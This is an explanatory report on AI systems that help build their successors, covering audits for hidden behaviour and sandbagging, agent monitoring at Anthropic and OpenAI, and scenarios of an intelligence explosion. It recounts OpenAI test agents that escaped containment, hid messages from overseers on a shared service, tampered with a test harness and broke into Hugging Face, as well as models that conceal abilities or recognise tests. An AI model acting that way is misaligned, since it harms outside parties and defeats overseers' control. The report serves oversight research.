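They then count which tokens most often show the largest increases. For example, a model trained on documents about baking cakes may give the token "cake" a higher score even in unrelated texts. The increase can be too small to affect what the model writes, but it still gives the auditor a clue.

A single pass of the method found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases implanted in models. An auditor would still have to work out what behaviour the tokens related to. In one model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code, the method also picked out a group of words in capital letters that came from the headings of the training documents and had nothing to do with the false facts.

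This approach suits self-modifying systems because their owners can keep every earlier version for comparison. But the comparison may produce false alarms, as it does with code. *Delta-Crosscoder*, a 2026 paper on a method that compares models' internal activity, reports no false findings in a test on two identical copies of a model. That test is useful, but an auditor of a self-training system would compare versions that differ in many harmless ways. It is also hard to tell which method works best, because researchers test methods differently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that they test one by how often it detects individual inputs that trigger hidden behaviour, and another by how well an AI agent describes what a model learned.

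### Searching models for hidden behaviour

Human auditors have sometimes found what other researchers hid in a model's weights. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden tendency to pursue reward hacking. But human auditors are expensive, and a team can't repeat an exercise once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a test for AI auditors.

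Researchers trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it when asked. One version gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs.

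The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many passages for the target model to continue, which could bring out behaviour that the target concealed in conversation. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2%. The researchers had trained that group on example conversations and then penalised confessions.

Tools that examined or altered the models' internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. These internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. One tool meant to make the models more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%. The models often reported faults they didn't have, so the investigator pursued false leads.

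Even the 58.0% figure is generous, because a run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. A real owner would not know which guess was right and might have to investigate all ten. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is not among the strongest current models, so a more capable investigator might do better.

One exercise shows how often human auditors can suspect a harmless model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do by performing badly on tests. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

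The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, and with permission to train the models, it still classified only two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

The final game had only five models and one team of auditors, too few to give a reliable error rate. The first team had also trained its models specifically to fool the auditors, which Taylor and colleagues say may make sandbagging harder to detect than if it arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, say that a behaviour researchers implant through narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely. A self-training system might drift diffusely without any attempt at concealment, so neither exercise shows how well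 an auditor would detect such drift.

Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. When Taylor and colleagues trained each sandbagger on a single correct answer from the relevant test, its full performance returned. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An owner could use this training without knowing which models were sandbagging, but would need to know which task to train them on, because training on other tasks didn't work.

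## What developers have observed in their own operations

Published experiments have followed self-modifying agents for a few runs at a time. Anthropic and OpenAI run far more agents on their own code and research, and some of this work goes into the models that will replace those agents. People still decide which models to train and release, so the agents don't install their own successors. But on Koch's wider view of what a system can include, a laboratory's staff, agents and training machinery together form a system that improves itself, and the agents are doing a growing share of the work.

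*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the evidence on this work "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### How much of the work agents do

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

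A share of lines doesn't show who decided what the code should do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. The table draws on the account of the August results in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

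| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Anything from nothing to less than AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under a person's close direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution alone | None of the work measured |

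The AL4 share was under 1% in February. A person supervises even at AL4, so the 26% doesn't measure how much work agents do unsupervised.

Anthropic's own models rated the tasks using records such as Slack messages. Those records may not show how closely a person directed a task, which is the difference between AL3 and AL4. If the true shares were 70% at AL3 and 20% at AL4, misclassifying one in twelve AL3 tasks as AL4 would raise the reported AL4 share to 26%. Errors of that size couldn't explain the whole rise since February unless the rating models or the staff's record-keeping also changed.

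OpenAI reported in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. These figures measure how long agents ran rather than what they achieved, so they include time spent on dead ends.

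People still had to steer the agents. Over six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, so these figures also depend partly on one model's assessment of others.

### Who sets the goal and the score

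Agents do best when people have set the goal and how to measure it. Anthropic gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run faster without failing any correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is, and that it doesn't translate into faster training of real models.

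A less tightly specified project shows how a good score can mislead. Anthropic's agents studied whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the resulting system did no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to the larger models Anthropic uses in its products.

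Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose the next step in an investigation. It selected 129 moments because the researcher had gone off course, and asked the models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models could be useful as advisers but not ready to direct the research.

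### How much faster development has become

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier.

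The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People remained in control and used the models mainly as research assistants.

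Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Part of the gap between 12 and 1.9 may come from people overestimating their own gains, which Anthropic acknowledges can happen. The rest could come from work that AI doesn't speed up. For example, if agents do 55 hours of a 100-hour project 12 times as fast, the whole project still takes about 50 hours, which is only about twice as fast.

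Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

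A company can also describe its findings to the public more simply than its own analysis supports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

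### What happens to human review

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code rather than useful results. But a reviewer has to read those lines whether or not they are useful. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take the whole working day. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

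*When AI builds itself* doesn't report how much merged code a person has read. A reviewer who falls behind can delay a change, skim it, or approve it unread, and a count of merged lines doesn't show whether anyone read them carefully. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one anecdote, but it describes a loss of understanding that would make later review harder.

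At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed code change before it can merge. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which engineers had missed. Engineers wrote the code in that test, however, and the reviewer might do worse on Claude's code if it overlooks the same mistakes that Claude tends to make.

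Anthropic's staff also correct Claude less often than they did a year ago. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions involving the most open-ended work, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly completed the task and needed no corrections. Better work would raise this rate, but less careful checking might too, because an error that neither the user nor the judge notices could be counted as a success.

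By August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, too many for a person to review, so Anthropic uses an automated monitor to check every action before the agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. This low rate could mean that agents rarely attempt anything harmful or that the monitor misses many harmful attempts.

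Another system looks for problems after the event. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 to people. Suppose 100 of each week's flagged transcripts contained a serious problem. People would see one of these about every 20 weeks if the automated review ranked transcripts no better than chance, and 50 every week if it ranked them perfectly. What developers learn about their agents therefore depends heavily on another model's judgement, and automated auditors vary widely in accuracy.

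Anthropic also disclosed that in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several warnings its staff saw before the attack.

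OpenAI meant to contain the agents in isolated environments that controlled their access to the internet. Some agents needed to install software, so the company hosted a service that supplied it from inside the research network. Many of these agents used the same login for it. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability.

The trouble began in training runs two months earlier. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which relied on files the agent could not open. The agent kept trying and attempted to reach the internet through the software service. On 12 May, another agent, missing a different file, used the service to leave a note asking other agents for it. More agents found these notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board.

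| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with help from the notes | An internal team, at around that time | Agents went on using the message board |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software service | A security tool, then on-call staff | Staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | OpenAI took the service offline and blocked known routes, then resumed testing on 7 July |
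| 8–13 July | Reached the internet by a new route and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Gained deeper access to OpenAI's own systems | A security tool, then responders | OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents to the attack |

OpenAI's staff first saw signs of the behaviour about 55 days before the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. Twenty-three days before the company made that link, staff decided not to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

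People were supervising the agents during this period and could have stopped them. On 27 June, the responders worked out that agents in the hacking test were using the software service as a message board. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the messages. Another approver for changes would not have helped much if that person had known as little as those leaders did.

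Hugging Face also had a reason to investigate, because the agents had broken into its systems. A self-modifying program that corrupted its own test scores might harm nobody outside the company for months, so no outside victim would raise the alarm.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, an independent research group, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the decision of 27 June or the response after the attack, for which the public depends on OpenAI's account.

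### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test instead of solving it as intended, and classes this as reward hacking. METR instead concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. Both explanations involve the score, and neither requires the agents to have been hostile towards Hugging Face.

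OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned goals. But impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents had all appeared in the May training runs, so the combination was less unusual than "outlier" suggests. A company that runs thousands of agents may also encounter rare combinations quite often. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs would occur about every ten days at a company that carries out 1,000 runs a day.

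OpenAI's safeguards for its public products might have reduced the danger. In a test devised after the incident, the company found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents used ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness. An automated reviewer used in OpenAI's products also flagged many dangerous actions in records of the incident. OpenAI ran both tests after it knew what had gone wrong, so they may overstate how well the safeguards would handle an unfamiliar failure.

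### Did the agents modify themselves?

The attacks OpenAI describes targeted the software service, the surrounding computer systems and outside companies. Breaking into these does not change an agent's own weights or training code. The incident therefore provides evidence about oversight and access, but little direct evidence about what happens when a system rewrites itself.

Some of the agents' actions still resemble failures found in experiments on self-modifying systems. One agent tried to tamper with the test harness by replacing a trusted piece of software with a version it controlled, which would have let it complete its task without solving it. The replacement reached OpenAI's internal store of software, but the company found no evidence that any other process had run it.

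Information also passed from one group of agents to another without any change in their weights. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. A company that replaced a badly behaved model with a well-behaved one could therefore still have the same problem if the new agents could read what the old ones left behind.

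Training may have contributed too. OpenAI had trained the internal research model while the message board and unintended internet access were available. If using them helped an agent earn a higher score, training could have reinforced the habit. OpenAI's training process would then have changed the weights, with no agent altering them directly. But the timing alone doesn't show that this happened, because a capable model might have found the same methods without such training.

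### Monitoring the agents' reasoning

OpenAI responded to the breach partly by expanding its use of monitors that read agents' written reasoning. It also searched the written reasoning, actions and final answers in millions of past runs for similar behaviour, and says hindsight helped it recognise more cases.

OpenAI acknowledges that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor" and says it cannot assume that safety will advance as fast as capability. When a system goes through many versions, a monitor that works on one may fail on a later one. Even a complete and accurate record of an agent's reasoning would leave some harm undetected, as the flawed tools in SEABench showed.

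An owner could test whether oversight is weakening by planting the same kinds of harmful plan in each version's work and measuring what share the monitor catches. A falling share would suggest that it is, even if the number of alarms stayed the same.

### What OpenAI paused

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It stopped the hacking test and cut off the agents' access to outside networks. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the internal model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another version that it had found still running.

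OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some experiments continued during the pause, mostly to test the new safety and security measures. By 6 September, the company reported that some work had resumed under stronger controls while other work remained paused.

Restricting one model may do little to reduce the total amount of training. On 7 August, OpenAI limited Astra, then its next model, to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total use in the workloads OpenAI examined fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says this pattern is consistent with researchers moving some training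 and experiments to models that the restrictions did not cover.

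## Expert judgement and the limits developers set

OpenAI restricted Astra because it judged that the model might have critical hacking abilities, though it had not yet established this. Judgement matters even more for systems that nobody has built. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, reports that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Researchers can't experiment on such a system yet, but companies and governments have to decide beforehand whether anyone should build one.

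### How past predictions turned out

Experts have misjudged the automation of AI research in both directions. In 2025, Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that makes training data for automating software engineering, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks autonomously. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in 2025 that AI could be writing all code within a year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share at his own company was above 90% in November 2026.

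METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed also surprised specialists. The commentator thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. His highest figure equals the lowest in METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

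Some experts have changed their minds about the danger of AI as well as the speed of its progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long believed that AI would advance relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports. His change of mind doesn't show which of the two views is correct.

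Nobody can yet check predictions of catastrophe the way they can check predictions about AI's programming ability. Someone who correctly predicted how quickly AI would learn to program could still be wrong about whether people will keep control of it.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) describes a study in which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, though they disagreed about when it would happen. If the 25 had been a random sample of the field, the share of the field holding this view could be anywhere from about 59% to 93%. The interviews don't establish how likely the risk is, because people can call a risk severe and urgent without thinking it likely.

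A 2023 survey asked almost 3,000 AI researchers about AI's capabilities. Together, they estimated a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that estimate is little evidence of whether anyone could still oversee it.

Even people who use the systems every day find it hard to judge their effects. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions. According to Infobae, METR later treated the informal polls behind the 12-fold productivity figure as very weak evidence.

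### Could automated research keep accelerating?

The most prominent warning comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They say preliminary evidence suggests this could happen, but they do not say it will.

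Their argument is that better AI systems do more and better research, which produces still better systems. In the simplest version of their model, A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Here λ describes how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If r = λ/β is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer.

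Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The first row below follows their calculation, and the others differ only in using a lower λ.

| r | Time for nine doublings | Speed of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | About 17 months | More than 10 times as fast |
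| 1.0 | About 40 months | Unchanged |
| 0.8 | About 75 months | Less than a third as fast |

The existing estimates of r are not enough to determine which row is right. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of these include values below 1. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make r look too high. Leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training could have the opposite effect.

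The model also can't hold indefinitely, because with r at 1.4 it would fit an infinite number of doublings into less than 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at the extreme, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each round of self-improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Recent models tend to neglect this condition. The largest training runs can take three months or more. If every generation took three months and doubled the quality of the software, quality would rise 16-fold a year, which is very fast but never infinite. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. His result weakens the most extreme predictions but doesn't show that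 people could keep up.

Computing power may impose a tighter limit. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if research experiments need proportionally more computing as frontier models grow. Researchers don't know whether experiments need this. Helen Toner of CSET says in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* that research also has to share data centres with paying customers.

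Chan and colleagues cite *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, on whether the loop can already sustain itself. The paper's criterion is whether AI could keep accelerating progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

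These findings are less independent than they look. Parker Whitfill is an author of the estimates of r, the study of computing limits and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. He and Cunningham also contributed to METR's assessment of Anthropic. The same mistaken assumption could affect all of this work, although shared authorship doesn't make it wrong.

### The case for gradual progress

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes a calmer view. In the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, he points out that people have used AI models to help build the next generation for years. He says attempts to have models train other models have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

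In a small experiment in March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave an agent called Autoresearch the job of speeding up the training of a small chatbot, which took just over two hours. After two days the agent had cut this to 1 hour 48 minutes, and after another five days to 1 hour 39 minutes. It saved about six minutes a day at first, then less than two. None of its changes was especially novel, though Karpathy had missed them all. But the agent was improving a chatbot rather than itself, so the test can't show whether a better agent would have kept up the early pace.

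Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, replies that AI companies are now much closer to bigger leaps. He points to the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI performs. That share doesn't measure how important the results are, so METR's measurement of faster progress is better evidence for his view.

METR cautions that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 15% higher than the one METR used, a 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.65-fold. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

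### Would safety research keep up?

Lermen argues that automation will speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. An agent can measure how fast a program runs, so it can try thousands of changes and keep the best. Researchers have no comparable measure of honesty or willingness to accept correction.

Suppose a dangerous capability and the safety method needed to control it would each take two years to develop without automation. If automation doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only 1.2 times as fast, the capability arrives after 12 months and the safety method after 20. The capability would then exist for eight months before anyone had the method to control it.

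Alignment tests are also harder to trust because a model may recognise them. Lermen cites Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview. In about 1% of transcripts, the model stated that it was being tested, but researchers found signs of this awareness in its internal activity in 29%. A search that kept whichever version scored best on these tests could favour models that are good at recognising tests.

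OpenAI replies that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Anthropic's agents succeeded in getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, which shows that some safety work can be automated. But people had chosen the scoring method, which supports Lermen's claim that automation works best where someone has already found a good one.

Lermen also estimates how much work people would have to oversee. Ten thousand agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second would produce about a trillion a day. A thousand full-time readers could read roughly 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth as much. The assumed speed is high, but agents a tenth as fast would still produce about 1,000 times more than those people could read. Reviewers need a reliable way to choose what to read if they don't read everything, and Lermen points out that building a trustworthy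 automated overseer is itself an unsolved alignment problem.

Reading a proposal doesn't guarantee an independent decision either. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which each AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option. The people it advised chose that option 86% of the time. Measuring the agents' influence would also require knowing how often people would have chosen the same option without advice. Still, the result is a reason for caution about relying on human approval as a safeguard.

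Pistillo and colleagues fear what they call a misalignment cycle, in which agents with the wrong goals corrupt the training or testing of their successors, and each generation passes the fault on. Salib argued that an AI would avoid building a successor whose goals it couldn't control, but an agent that could pass on its own goals would lack that reason to stop. Sarma and colleagues add that even an aligned agent could pose this risk, because an outsider who took control of an AI research agent could use its insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models to subtly influence later systems.

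### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic tries to turn such concerns into a measurable limit in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Over a few months in 2026, assessments moved from below that threshold to above it.

| Assessment | Finding |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Research is faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
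| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, 5 November | About 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| Anthropic's stock-market filing, 10 November | The company has met the threshold |

The last two findings are compatible. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones.

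METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic announced the crossing almost four months late.

A numerical threshold still leaves much to interpretation. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers that figure very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. A company could therefore judge itself to be above or below the threshold, depending on whether it counts the whole acceleration or only AI's part. METR's range is much wider than the difference between those two figures.

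Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the threshold. METR's review provides an outside check, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for this work. But METR relies on AI companies for access and for free use of their models. Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped from the assessment midway.

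Crossing the threshold does not appear to trigger a pause. Anthropic has said it would slow or temporarily pause development if its global competitors verifiably did the same, a condition that depends on other companies rather than on its own measurements. It is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as agents take over more research, but has not said which ones.

OpenAI described the same danger in its 2023 Preparedness Framework, warning that a self-improving model could produce gains faster than people could anticipate or react to. In September 2026 the company said that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that any decision to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. An outsider could not check these conditions against a number, unlike Anthropic's twofold test.

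### What the law requires of systems used only inside a company

The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so a law that applied only to released products would not have covered it. Laws in California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to produce safety frameworks or protocols. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice have agreed to share safety reports on their models with the EU's AI Office.

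These rules give governments little information about AI self-improvement inside companies. Chan and colleagues say that mandatory reporting either does not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or does not specify what companies must measure. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require companies to disclose how much review and decision-making they have handed to AI agents. Sarma and colleagues find similar gaps in reporting, including a lack of information on how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments and how much of the improvement in new models comes from ideas generated by AI.

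Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce (the FRONTIER Act) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (the AI Kill Switch Act). Officials could use such powers in time only if they knew that something was going wrong.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how long people take to review and fix the problems that automated monitors flag. Anthropic's staff now review roughly 50 transcripts a week. At that rate, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows how much faster.

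They also want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, and to test the people who make them. The US Transportation Security Administration already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. An AI company could mix deliberately flawed proposals with those its agents write and count how many of the flawed ones its managers approve.
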